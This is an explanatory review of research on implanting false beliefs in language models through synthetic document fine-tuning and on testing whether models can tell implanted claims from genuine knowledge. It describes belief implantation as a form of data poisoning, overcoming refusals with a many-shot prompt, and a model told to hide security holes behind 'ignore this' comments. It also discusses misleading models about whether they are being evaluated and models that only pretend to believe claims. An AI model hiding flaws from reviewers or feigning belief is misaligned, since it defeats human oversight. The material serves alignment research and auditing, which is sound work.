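# Whether language models can tell implanted claims from their genuine knowledge

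## What is being asked, and how claims are implanted

A large language model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, when it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Researchers can alter that knowledge afterwards, for example by synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which continues the training on thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that all treat a chosen claim, usually a false one, as true. Models trained this way tend to repeat the claim, reason from it and act on it. Whether they can still tell it apart from what they learned in ordinary training is a separate question.

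The standard oven temperature for a cake is 350°F. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, on documents that gave the temperature as 450°F and recommended frozen butter instead of room-temperature butter. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) also implanted the 450°F figure, then gave the model tasks that didn't mention it. When asked to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run, the model reasoned from 450°F.

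Implanting a claim may not erase the old figure. In one transcript that Slocum and colleagues print, a model with the same implanted claim acknowledges in its reasoning that 350°F is common advice, but still settles on 450°F. An experimenter could use several tests, which may not agree, to see whether such a model can tell the implanted claim (450°F) from its genuine knowledge, which once included the reference claim (350°F). The experimenter could offer the model both figures and ask which is right, or ask how plausible 450°F sounds. The experimenter could also ask what the model was recently trained on, warn it that something in its training was false, or look for a trace of the difference in its internal activations.

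### The recipe

Implanting a claim starts with a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. The context gives evidence for the claim and settles questions that a single sentence would leave open, such as whether the Earth's year changes length if gravity weakens with the cube of distance. For the false claim that financial markets follow the Fibonacci sequence, Slocum and colleagues use a context with an invented researcher, an analysis of 14 million trades and a hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23%. Wang and colleagues also write a context for the true version of each claim and generate their test questions from both contexts.

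The researchers derive a list of key facts from the false universe context. For each fact, a language model lists types of document where it might naturally appear online, turns each type into more specific ideas, and writes several documents for each idea. The model is given the whole context at every stage so that the documents do not contradict one another. Each document is then critiqued and rewritten, which removes leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]" and accidental statements of the true fact. Wang and colleagues first reported a large gain from this revision but issued a correction in June 2025. A bug had left the model without the context when it wrote the first drafts, and the gain was more modest once the bug was fixed. Slocum and colleagues found that one round of revision helped and that a second left the result unchanged or slightly worse.

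Slocum and colleagues varied the properties of the documents one at a time. They found that it mattered a lot whether the documents agreed with the universe context and whether they stated the claim directly, while realism mattered little. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones made no difference. With the number of documents held at 40,000, using a wider range of document prompts left the model's answers to direct questions about the same but made it much more likely to use the claim in indirectly related reasoning.

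Before fine-tuning the model, Slocum and colleagues asked it to rate samples of the training documents, and it judged those on most subjects to be highly synthetic. Training on them still changed its answers. A model can therefore detect signs of generated text when asked to look for them, but it is unclear whether it still associates any of those signs with the claim after training.

Training itself uses a pretraining-style loss. For a document made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) x₁ to x_T, the training minimizes

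−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

the sum over all the tokens of how badly the model predicted each one from those before it. The model thus learns the text of the documents as it once learned web pages, although it is by now a chat assistant, and nobody trains it on answers to questions about cakes. Whatever it later tells a user about oven temperatures has carried over from reading.

Slocum and colleagues add two precautions, mixing in an equal number of ordinary web documents and putting a short fixed tag in front of every synthetic document. The tag is masked, meaning that it appears in the model's input but its tokens are left out of the loss. The model learns to produce documents about 450°F cakes after the tag, and is less likely to produce them elsewhere. Without these precautions, the implanted claim becomes more salient, meaning that the model mentions it when answering questions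 that have little to do with it. The tag also affects what the model reports when asked about its recent training.

### The common set-up

In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents with the masked tag and 40,000 web documents. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens, for a total of about 20 million tokens per claim, which cost roughly $80 to generate. A model typically begins to favor the implanted claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents continue to help implant less plausible claims.

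Others have since adopted the recipe. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a set of working notes for researchers, mostly follows the same pipeline but uses a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write the documents. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one model on documents about thousands of different claims, with each document preceded by its claim in the prompt. They wanted the model to adopt any new claim from its prompt without further training.

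How plausible a claim was to begin with greatly affects the outcome, and Slocum and colleagues sort their 24 claims into four classes.

- **Egregious** claims conflict with basic science or history. An example is that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Wang and colleagues put the cake claim in this class.
- **Subtle** claims are technical falsehoods that appear plausible until someone inspects them, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
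- **Before the knowledge cutoff**: false accounts of events that the model's pretraining text covers. One is that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. The pretraining text contradicts this, but no general knowledge of the world does.
- **After the knowledge cutoff**: false accounts of events later than that text, such as that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025.

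The class of a claim limits what a model can use to tell that the claim was implanted. A model implanted with the inverse cube law can still check it against the rest of physics. A model implanted with the claim about Indonesia was never trained on anything that contradicts it, so any doubt has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from signs of how it learned the claim. Agreement with claims of this last class is also weak evidence that the implanting worked. Slocum and colleagues chose newsworthy true events, which tend to be surprising, so the false versions often seemed more likely to the model even before fine-tuning.

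Two other methods, prompting and mechanistic editing, serve as contrasts. Prompting asserts the claim in the model's instructions and leaves its weights unchanged. Slocum and colleagues had another model write 20 versions that were as convincing as possible, then kept the most effective. For mechanistic editing they used AlphaEdit, which changes specific weights so that a subject such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to a new object.

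### Two abilities

"Telling the claim apart" covers two abilities. Truth discrimination is judging the implanted claim false and the reference claim true. Origin discrimination is recognizing that a claim came from recent fine-tuning, whatever one makes of its truth. A model may have either without the other, which allows four kinds of model. Asked about the cake claim, and answering candidly, they would respond like this:

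| Abilities | Do cakes bake at 350°F or 450°F? | Did the 450°F figure come from recent fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| Truth and origin discrimination | 350°F | Yes, and it is wrong |
| Truth discrimination only | 350°F | No, it is an ordinary baking mistake |
| Origin discrimination only | 450°F | Yes, and it is correct |
| Neither | 450°F | No, it is standard baking knowledge |

People often have origin discrimination without truth discrimination. Someone who read a surprising fact in last week's newspaper can remember reading it there and still believe it. In the reverse case, a model could reject 450°F because the figure conflicts with everything else it has learned about ovens, but have no indication of where the figure came from.

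The two are easy to confuse in experiments. If every implanted claim is false, a test that separates implanted claims from genuine knowledge may be detecting falsehood or recency, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Slocum and colleagues therefore implant true claims as well in some experiments. The answers in the table are also only evidence of an ability. After fine-tuning, a model may habitually answer "450°F" even though its activations still mark that answer as false. And if baking has become highly salient to a model, it might mention cakes when asked about its recent training only because it now mentions cakes often.

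### What "believes" means, and why the question matters

Researchers often say that models believe implanted claims, but they use the word in a limited sense. Wang and colleagues loosely define belief in a fact as "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide ...", and say it is uncertain whether language models have beliefs in a meaningful sense. Sutradhar and Roger use the word in the same way. Slocum and colleagues set a stricter standard for deep belief, which requires the model to apply the claim in related tasks, keep to it when challenged, and represent it in its activations as it represents genuine knowledge.

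A definition based on behavior can include a model that acts on a claim but can still identify it as false. Wang and colleagues reported that a model solved physics problems with the inverse cube law but rejected that law when it saw both accounts of gravity side by side. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs (2025)* cautions against assuming that a fine-tuned model believes the intended claim, because the model may be playing a role or may believe the claim only in some contexts. According to the paper, it is about as hard to establish what a fine-tuned model believes as it is for any other model.

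How much this matters depends on the use. In unlearning, researchers overwrite a model's dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods, so that an attacker who gets past its refusals gets instructions that do not work. Wang and colleagues did this for topics including how to make ricin and methamphetamine. When they overcame the model's refusals with a prompt of 400 examples, the model almost always gave the false version. Truth discrimination would undo the protection if an attacker could get the model to use it, because the attacker could then get the true version. Origin discrimination alone would reveal less, though it could still show the attacker which answers to distrust.

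Test models raise a different problem. Researchers build models with known flaws, called model organisms, and give them to teams who try to find the flaw without being told what it is. SDF is one way to implant the flaw. If the model can name what it was recently trained to believe, an auditing team may succeed just by asking, and the exercise will have measured a side effect of the fine-tuning instead of the auditing method. This problem comes from origin discrimination, and it can arise even if the model believes every implanted claim. Sutradhar and Roger consider a related use, which is to make a model believe during a safety evaluation that it is not being evaluated. This fails if the model can tell that the claim is false.

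Some uses of implanted claims still work when the model can tell them fairly well from its genuine knowledge. Wang and colleagues implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment telling them to ignore it. When they then instructed the model to hide security holes in its code, it sometimes added such comments, which would help a monitor find the holes. It added them even though it recognized the claim as false when asked to weigh it against the truth. Wang and colleagues also think that developers who want to mislead a misaligned model about how closely they watch it might only need to make it more uncertain.

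They also advise caution about using SDF outside research, partly because models that come to expect it may stop trusting what people tell them. They recommend that a developer who does use it on a widely deployed model tell the model so, without necessarily revealing which claims were inserted. A model told this knows that some of what it learned is false, and how well it could identify the false claims depends on the two abilities above.

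## Asking the model which of two claims is true

The most direct test of truth discrimination is to show the model the implanted claim and the reference claim together and ask which is true. If a model trained on the cake claim picks 350°F over 450°F, it appears to have kept its genuine knowledge. If it picks 450°F, the implanted claim appears to have displaced that knowledge. One answer isn't enough to establish either conclusion, because the same model can choose differently depending on how the experimenter asks the question.

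### Four ways to put the question

Wang and colleagues use four tests. The examples in the right-hand column show how each might look for the cake claim.

| Test | What the model gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge question (MCQ Knowledge) | A factual question with four options, one of which fits the implanted claim. The true answer may be missing. | How hot should the oven be: 250, 300, 400 or 450°F? |
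| Two-option test (MCQ Distinguish) | A factual question with one option for each claim | 350°F or 450°F? |
| Open question (Open-Ended Belief) | A question without options. Another language model judges which claim the reply fits. | How should I set my oven for a sponge cake? |
| Context comparison (Generative Distinguish) | Both universe contexts, and a request to reason about which is more likely to be true | Two accounts of professional baking, one built around each temperature |

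All four scores count the answers that fit the implanted claim, so a low score indicates truth discrimination.

The knowledge question is the least demanding test. When the true answer is not among the options, a model that still treats 350°F as the correct temperature for baking cakes can pick 450°F because that number often appeared with cakes in its training. The two-option test always includes the true answer, so the model must choose between the two claims. The open question mentions neither claim, so the model must supply a temperature itself. The context comparison gives the model a detailed case for each claim before it chooses.

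Wang and colleagues' four tests differ in whether anything alerts the model that the claim may be fake and whether the model may reason before it answers. In the context comparison, the model is alerted and may reason. Wang and colleagues expect the same in realistic use, since a model working on a long task may come across information that points to the true claim, reason about it and drop the false one.

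Slocum and colleagues use the same design under the name Context Comparison.

### Scoring a two-option question

Slocum and colleagues use 40 two-option questions for each implanted claim. In one example, the model must choose the equation for gravitational attraction. Option A is the inverse square law, option B is the inverse cube law, and the model must reply with only the letter. The simplest score is the share of questions on which the model chooses the implanted answer.

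A finer score uses the probabilities behind the letter. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. Let *a* be the natural logarithm of the probability of the implanted answer's letter, and *b* the same for the true answer's letter. The model's preference for the implanted answer is then

p = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

Suppose a = −0.4 and b = −1.6. The two letters then have probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.20, and the remaining 0.13 belongs to other tokens, such as the first word of a longer reply. Excluding those tokens gives p = 0.67 / 0.87, or about 0.77, so the model moderately favors the implanted answer.

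Dividing the top and bottom by exp(a) gives p = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)), so p depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. With a = −5.4 and b = −6.6, p is again 0.77, but the two letters together have a probability of less than 1%. The model was almost certainly about to write something else, perhaps a refusal or an objection that neither option is right. An experimenter who reports p should also check this combined probability, exp(a) + exp(b).

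The letter count and the average of p can also differ. A model with p = 0.77 on all 40 questions would choose the implanted answer 40 times out of 40 if it always gave the likelier letter. Judging by the letter count alone, a reader would think the model had fully adopted the implanted claims, even though it still gave the reference claims some probability.

Models may favor one answer letter regardless of the claim it labels. If a model has a bias of size c toward the letter A, then a − b is too high by c when the implanted answer is A and too low by c when it is B. Asking each question in both orders and averaging the two differences cancels the bias.

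The score after training should also be compared with the original model's score. For example, two claims could both reach p = 0.77 after training, even if the original model gave one 0.70 because it described a plausible event the model had never read about, and the other 0.01 because it contradicted basic physics. The log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal a − b. They would rise by about 0.35 for the plausible claim and about 5.8 for the physics claim, so training would have changed the model's preference far more for the physics claim. Slocum and colleagues compute normalized probabilities of this kind for the original model and use them to predict how well training will implant each claim.

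This method doesn't carry over directly to the context comparison, because there the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and the probability of the final letter depends on what reasoning it happened to write. To estimate the model's preference, an experimenter has to sample several complete replies and count how often the model picks each claim.

### Twelve claims, four tests

Wang and colleagues tested twelve false claims: four about events after the knowledge cutoff, four about earlier events, and four that were egregious. In one claim about events after the cutoff, the $500 billion Stargate project for AI infrastructure became a $5 billion "Gateway" project for AI research. In one about earlier events, twelve nations were bidding for the 2034 FIFA World Cup, though Saudi Arabia was in fact the only bidder. The egregious claims were the cake claim, the inverse cube law, the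 supposed discovery in 2024 of a dwarf planet called MakeMake II, and the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location. Slocum and colleagues later added the class of subtle technical falsehoods.

Their main model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually trained on 40,000 documents. They repeated the tests on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and R1 Distill 70B, which was trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

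In all three classes, the trained models chose the implanted answer over the true one in the two-option test, and their replies to open questions also tended to fit the implanted claim. In the context comparison, however, the models became better at telling the two claims apart. They sided with the implanted claim less often when its class was less plausible, with the highest scores for events after the cutoff, lower scores for events before it and the lowest for the egregious claims.

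Some of these scores are less impressive when compared with those of the original models. On the knowledge question, guessing among four options should give 25%, but the original models scored higher because the wording sometimes gave the answer away. On the two-option test, they already preferred some of the false accounts of recent events. When asked open questions about events around or after their cutoff, models declined to answer about 50% of the time before training and 20% after. Wang and colleagues left these refusals out of the score, so the scores before and after training cover different selections of questions and are only roughly comparable.

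Two further checks suggest that the implanted answers were not tied to the exact form of the training. The training documents were in English, but the results stayed roughly the same when Wang and colleagues translated the tests into several other languages. Further fine-tuning on unrelated mathematical reasoning also did not lower the scores. If the implanted claim had only superficially overridden the old knowledge, one might have expected either change to weaken it.

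### Why the context comparison is harder

Slocum and colleagues found the same ordering of the tests on a larger set of claims. Scores on the two-option test were similar to those on open questions, while the context comparison was harder to pass. On egregious claims, neither of the methods they compared, SDF and prompting, led the model to choose the false context at a high rate, even though the researchers had picked each prompt for its score on this test.

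The two easier tests give similar scores, even though an open question about baking doesn't mention 350°F and the two-option test prints it next to the implanted figure. If a reminder were enough to revive the old knowledge, scores would be clearly lower on the two-option test. Something else in the context comparison must therefore make the difference. That test gives the model a full account of the true claim, explicitly raises the question of which account to trust, and lets the model reason at length.

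Wang and colleagues reran the tests with the true universe context in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's question. On the two-option test, the trained models switched to the true answer. Scores on the open questions and the context comparison fell much less. This is unsurprising for the context comparison, because its question already includes the true context and a second copy adds little.

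A control that Slocum and colleagues ran makes it doubtful that the switch is genuine knowledge resurfacing. They gave trained models a fictional web search that returned the true context, and the models gave up the implanted claim much more often. They also gave the original model a search that returned the *false* context. For most classes of claim, it moved toward the false claim about as far as the trained models had moved toward the true one. Models follow authoritative text in their context, whether it is true or false. Text from a web search moved them most and text in the system prompt least.

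The context comparison is less exposed to this problem because both accounts appear in the same setting. Their effects on the answer should partly cancel, so the choice depends more on how well each account fits the rest of the model's knowledge. This makes it the better test of whether the model can tell true claims from false ones, but the model could still choose by style if the false context reads more like a sales pitch. Matching the two contexts for tone and length would reduce that risk.

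What about the reasoning? Wang and colleagues observe that models recover the true claim more often when they can reason, so one might expect more reasoning to help more. Slocum and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba trained to reason before it answers. They implanted six claims, two each from the egregious, subtle and before-cutoff classes, and lengthened the reasoning in four ways:

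- They told the model to think for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps.
- They asked for increasingly rigorous analysis from first principles.
- They asked it to think aloud for a simulated period, from five seconds to a full working day.
- They forced an exact number of reasoning tokens, by cutting off reasoning that ran over and preventing the model from stopping early.

In each case they also told the model to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether it contradicted other facts. None of the methods consistently lowered the implanted claim's score on open questions, and extra reasoning also had little effect on the context comparison. They limited the reasoning to about 1,200 tokens because the model repeated itself beyond that.

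The transcripts offer a possible explanation. On open questions, the model changed sides mid-reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. Once it started from one temperature, it tended to keep defending it. The rare changes went mostly from false to true on egregious claims, but mostly from true to false on more plausible ones, so longer reasoning does not consistently move the model toward the truth. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current reasoning training gives models no incentive to question firmly held beliefs. If so, the result could change for models trained to question them, and the flat curve reflects the habits of one 2025 model more than what reasoning can achieve.

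The result for the context comparison is also an average over six claims, only two of them egregious. On open questions, the extra reasoning made little difference for any class of claim, but in the context comparison a modest effect on the two egregious claims could be too small to show in that average.

### How the documents and the model affect the choice

The model reads the false universe context during the context comparison, so how closely that text resembles its training documents matters. Wang and colleagues compared training on a million tokens of ordinary synthetic documents with training on a million tokens of rephrased universe contexts, and the two gave comparable scores on this test. But Slocum and colleagues found that paraphrases of the context do much less than varied documents to make a model use the claim in indirectly related reasoning. A model can evidently learn to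 choose the false account when it sees it again without having integrated the claim into the rest of its knowledge.

When Slocum and colleagues replaced all the technical language in the documents with lay terms, scores also fell on some tests, most of all on the context comparison. They explain that the universe contexts are highly technical, so the model met the claim in a form it had not trained on. They add that the rewriting often made the documents more generic in other ways, so it is hard to say exactly what lowered the scores. Either way, a model can choose the true account partly because the false one is unfamiliar in style, in which case a low score reflects a gap in the training as much as any judgment about truth.

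The number of training documents affects some tests more than others. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the models already gave the implanted answer at high rates by 10,000 documents, both on open questions and in the two-option test. Scores on egregious claims and on the context comparison were still rising after that. An experimenter who stopped at 10,000 documents might well find that a model chooses the implanted answer in the two-option test but the true account in the context comparison, and might conclude that the model recognizes the claim as false when it reflects. Some of that difference between the tests would disappear with more training.

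Repeating a small set of documents only partly substitutes for training on many distinct ones. With the number of training steps fixed, Slocum and colleagues could use far fewer distinct documents for plausible claims without getting worse results. But for the claim that reviewers skip code after an "ignore" comment, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 lowered the score on open questions from 80% to 50%.

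So far, more capable models have been no less likely to accept false claims, even though they have more knowledge that conflicts with them. Wang and colleagues trained three Claude models of increasing capability (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) on the egregious claims and found roughly constant scores overall. They then tried the GPT family and a set of models that shared an architecture and training text and differed only in size. Each time, scores on the two-option test and the context comparison stayed flat or rose as capability increased.

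Slocum and colleagues extended the tests to models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, using the same mix of six claims as in the reasoning experiments. Scores on open questions varied little with model size because they were already close to the ceiling. On both pairwise tests, larger models chose the implanted claim more often. The proposed explanation is that larger models learn more from the same amount of fine-tuning data. If so, the trend reflects better learning of the false claim and doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are worse at judging which claim is true.

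Gemma, and Qwen 3 with its reasoning switched off, scored about 20% lower than Llama on the two pairwise tests. Slocum and colleagues developed their recipe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which may partly explain that model's high scores.

The strongest results came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, especially GPT-4.1 itself, but they are not quite comparable with the rest. OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not accept plain documents, so Slocum and colleagues trained these models on invented conversations in which the assistant endorses the false claim. This training is close to what the tests measure, which is how an assistant answers a user's question. The GPT-4.1 result shows that a capable model will adopt the claim under direct training, but it is weaker evidence about how such a model would treat a claim it had only seen in documents. Wang and colleagues likewise say that their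 experiments don't rule out more advanced models recovering the truth through introspection, knowledge of the technique or a more robust picture of the world.

### A model that is only pretending

A more basic objection to all these tests is that a model may choose the implanted answer because it is playing along. Wang and colleagues saw a first sign of this when they put the false universe context in the system prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. Prompting worked at least as well as SDF for the more plausible claims, though much worse for implausible ones. The prompted model chose implanted answers even though a system prompt does not replace a model's knowledge of past events.

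Slocum and colleagues gave the original model the false universe context, told it that the content was false, and instructed it to answer every question as if the content were true. The model scored well on open questions and on the two-option test. It could almost certainly tell the true claim from the false one, since its instructions identified the false account. A model can therefore score highly on these tests even if it can tell the two claims apart.

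An independent replication in 2025 added support for the same objection. To implant the false claim that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content, it trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 10,000 documents for three passes. It then used 50 questions for each of the four tests. The untrained model scored close to zero on almost everything. Stating the claim in the system prompt substantially raised only the score on the knowledge question. Adding ten examples of answers that went along with blatant falsehoods, such as the Pacific Ocean being smaller than Lake Superior, raised the scores above those of the fine-tuned model on all four tests. A plain instruction to pretend produced scores of 100% on all four, including the context comparison.

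The replication concludes that the tests cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is playing the part of someone who believes it. One objection is that models usually answer sincerely unless told to pretend, and a test can be sound under normal conditions even if someone can deliberately fool it. The replication accepts this objection for models in ordinary use but not for the development of methods like SDF. A researcher who keeps adjusting the training to raise these scores may end up with a method that teaches the model to act as if it believes the claim, and the scores would not reveal this.

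Slocum and colleagues report that the pretending model's score dropped sharply when they also told it to scrutinize its own reasoning, while fine-tuned models held on to the claim better. In the replication, the pretending model's scores stayed nearly perfect under similar pressure. The two experiments worded the instruction to pretend almost identically, but they used different claims and put different amounts of supporting detail in the prompt. It isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

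A better approach is to use scenarios in which a false answer would cause real harm, so that going along with the claim conflicts with the model's training to avoid harm. When Slocum and colleagues did this, the pretending model now gave the false answer much less often than the fine-tuned one on subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff. This is fairly good evidence that fine-tuning does something other than teach a role, at least for those two kinds of claim. It is not conclusive, because models sometimes produce harmful text within a scene they recognize as fictional.

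The replication tried a version of this idea with the claim that bleach is an effective sports drink, asking questions in which the user clearly intended to drink it. All the scores were low, and the pretending model's was the highest, at about 20%. But the fine-tuned model had also scored very low on the open questions and the context comparison, so it had probably not learned the claim well, perhaps because the documents contradicted themselves. If so, its result here is little evidence of whether a model would act on a false claim it had learned.

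### Reading the answer

The bleach model illustrates why a model's choice of the true claim is hard to interpret. The model may have learned the implanted claim and judged it to be false, or the training may have failed, so that it answers much as the original model would. Only in the first case has the model told an implanted claim apart from its genuine knowledge.

When a trained model picks the true claim in the two-option test, it may have learned the implanted claim and rejected it, or the implanting may have failed. A knowledge question can separate these cases. For example, Slocum and colleagues implanted a false claim about the August 2022 Kansas vote on an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution. Voters rejected the amendment, but in the false universe context it passed by 52% to 48%. If a trained model answers "rejected" in the two-option test, the experimenter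 can then ask what margin is given in accounts where the amendment passed, and offer four margins including 52% to 48%. A model can answer this correctly while considering the whole story false. If it picks the implanted margin much more often than the original model does, it has learned the story and rejected it. If it does no better than the original model, the implanting probably failed. This comparison is essential because the wording of a question can hint at the answer.

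A model can answer the knowledge question correctly without believing the claim, so the question is a poor measure of belief but a good test of whether the model learned the claim.

Evidence that a model uses a claim elsewhere can also show that it learned the claim. Wang and colleagues trained one model on the inverse cube law and another on the claim about "ignore" comments. Both models used their claim in practice but rejected it in the context comparison, so a failure to learn the claim doesn't explain the rejection. These two cases are the clearest examples of truth discrimination in the pairwise tests. They are limited evidence about other kinds of claims, since a false account of one past event gives a model far less to check than a law of physics does.

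A model that chooses the implanted claim has failed to discriminate on that question, but it may still succeed on another, as the physics example shows. Wang and colleagues suggest a stricter standard for future work, which is to fine-tune the model to distinguish true beliefs from inserted false ones and see whether it still fails. The experimenter would have to test the model on implanted claims left out of this training, since it could otherwise memorize the right answers. If the model still failed, it would be much harder to argue that it had the ability but the questions hadn't brought it out.

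For events after the knowledge cutoff, a model's choice of the false account is even less informative, because the original model had no genuine knowledge of the event and may already have preferred that account. Comparing the original model's preference with the trained model's can show that the documents had an effect, but not that training removed an ability to tell the two accounts apart, since the original model may never have had that ability.

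The model's choice between 350°F and 450°F also doesn't show whether it can say where the 450°F figure came from. Two models may choose the same temperature even if only one can identify the figure's source. Rewording the choice can't distinguish them, because the question is about ovens and the models differ in what they can say about their training.

The companion question here is whether the model learned the 450°F figure in its recent fine-tuning. A yes alone is weak evidence, because the question suggests that answer. The experimenter also needs to ask about claims the model learned in pretraining, and about true claims that researchers implanted with the same kind of documents. A model with origin discrimination should say no to the pretraining claims and yes to the implanted ones, whether they are true or false. If it says yes only to the claims it considers false, it is still judging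 truth, not origin.

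## Asking how plausible the implanted claim is

A model's choice of 450°F over 350°F doesn't show how firmly it believes either figure. Suppose an experimenter asks the model to rate statements from 1 (impossible) to 10 (true), and it gives 6 to the 450°F claim, 4 to the 350°F claim and 10 to the statement that yeast makes bread rise. This model would choose 450°F in a two-option test, yet it believes the implanted claim less firmly than an ordinary truth. Another model might give both temperatures a 9 because it treats them as two accepted ways to bake a cake. Its forced choice wouldn't show that it had kept the old figure.

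A single rating is hard to interpret, since some models use the top of a scale more freely than others. The experimenter can get around this by also asking for ratings of plain truths and plain falsehoods that have nothing to do with the training. If the truths average T, the falsehoods average F and the implanted claim gets r, then

position = (r − F) / (T − F).

A position of 0 means the model rates the claim like an ordinary falsehood, and 1 means it rates the claim like an ordinary truth. With r = 6, T = 9.5 and F = 1.5, the position is 4.5 / 8, or about 0.56. Adding one point to every rating would not change the position.

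The timing of the question also matters. Plausibility ratings from the original model show how hard a claim is likely to be to implant. To find out whether the trained model still distinguishes the implanted claim from its genuine knowledge, the experimenter has to ask after training.

### Ratings before implanting

Slocum and colleagues asked the original model to rate each of their 24 false claims from 1 to 10, where 1 meant impossible, 5 meant false but conceivable and 10 meant true. They then checked how well these ratings predicted how successfully each claim was implanted. Because success is a share of answers, they fitted an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. The ratings were a fairly weak predictor.

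The original model's normalized log probabilities for the false answers in the two-option test predicted success better. Averaged over each claim's questions, they gave an r² near 0.6 on most measures, which means the curve accounts for about 60% of the variation between claims.

With only 24 claims, the figure is imprecise. If we treat it as an ordinary squared correlation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.8. The figure also reflects where each claim ended up rather than how far training moved it, so a claim that starts near the top and stays there strengthens the correlation even if the documents did very little. And if the measure of success reuses the two-option questions, any wording that favors the false answer will raise both the prediction and the outcome. The check is still useful because asking a few dozen questions takes far less work than producing 40,000 documents.

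Slocum and colleagues don't test any explanation for why a model's stated rating predicts less than the probabilities behind its answers, but the design of the scale suggests several.

The scale combines two judgments, whether a claim is false and whether it is conceivable. A model that has learned that the golfer Dustin Johnson moved to LIV Golf should give a 5 to the claim that he refused. It might also give a 5 to a somewhat unlikely event that it has no information about. The documents have to overcome contrary knowledge only for the claim about Johnson.

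The plausibility rating also applies to the claim alone, while the log probability measure compares it with a competing claim. The claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane may therefore sound reasonable by itself but score poorly against the real mechanism.

Whole numbers are coarse, too. A model could give 2 to two claims even if it assigned one of the false answers a probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10,000. An experimenter can recover some of this detail from the probability that the model gives to each possible rating k, by computing

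expected rating = Σ k · P(k).

Suppose the model puts a probability of 0.45 on a rating of 4, 0.40 on 5 and 0.15 on 7 for one claim. For another, it puts 0.60 on 4 and 0.40 on 2. The most likely rating is 4 in both cases, but the expected ratings are 4.85 and 3.2.

Finally, a chat assistant's training affects how it expresses uncertainty, including in the ratings it gives. A model that has learned to sound cautious may avoid 1 and 10 whatever its underlying probabilities are.

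### Ratings after implanting

The most informative experiment would ask the trained model to rate the implanted claim in a mixed list of plain truths and plain falsehoods. Few such comparisons have been published. The closest is a blog post, *What happens when you train models on false facts*, which covers three egregious claims and two small Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The probabilities it reports come from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, not from ratings the model stated. The comparison set contained 40 simple statements, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China (true) and that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games* (false).

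| Implanted claim | Model | Claim before | Claim after | Plain truths after | Plain falsehoods after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False baking instructions | 3B | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| False baking instructions | 8B | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| New dwarf planet in 2024 | 3B | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| New dwarf planet in 2024 | 8B | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics depends on location | 3B | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
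| Mathematics depends on location | 8B | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

In the 8B model, the baking claim was roughly halfway between falsehood and truth, with a position of (0.47 − 0.04) / (0.83 − 0.04), or 0.54. In the 3B model, its position was 0.82. A forced choice could miss this pattern, in which the model has moved a long way toward accepting the claim but still treats it differently from an ordinary truth. The other two claims reached or passed the average for plain truths, or came very close to it.

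The dwarf planet claim, however, is a poor test because it scored 0.85 and 0.94 on the probe before any training, although the discovery never happened. "A new dwarf planet was discovered in 2024" reads like ordinary science news, and the probe may have responded to that. Only the baking claim clearly scored as false in both models before training, and only it stayed below the truths afterward. This fits the idea that models keep some ability to distinguish implanted claims from truths when they firmly represented those claims as false before training, but one claim in two small models can't establish it.

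The scores for plain truths and falsehoods also changed. Before training, they averaged 0.90 and 0.02 in the 8B model, a gap of 0.88. After training on a false claim, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78, mostly because the truths scored lower. In the 3B model the gap shrank less, and mainly because the falsehoods scored higher. Two sets of ordinary conversations left the 8B model's gap unchanged. Training on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75, about as much as the false claims did, so false content can't be the only cause. A large change in the kind of text the model is trained on may be enough.

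The same experiments tested how a statement's starting probability affected how far it shifted. Statements that should become more likely if the implanted claim were true rose most when they started low, with a rank correlation of −0.67 between starting point and shift. The trend was weaker for their negations (−0.39) and absent for unrelated statements. This is compatible with the finding that plausible claims are easier to implant, because the two results measure different things. A claim that starts at 0.85 will probably finish higher than one that starts at 0.09, even if it moves less because it has less room to rise.

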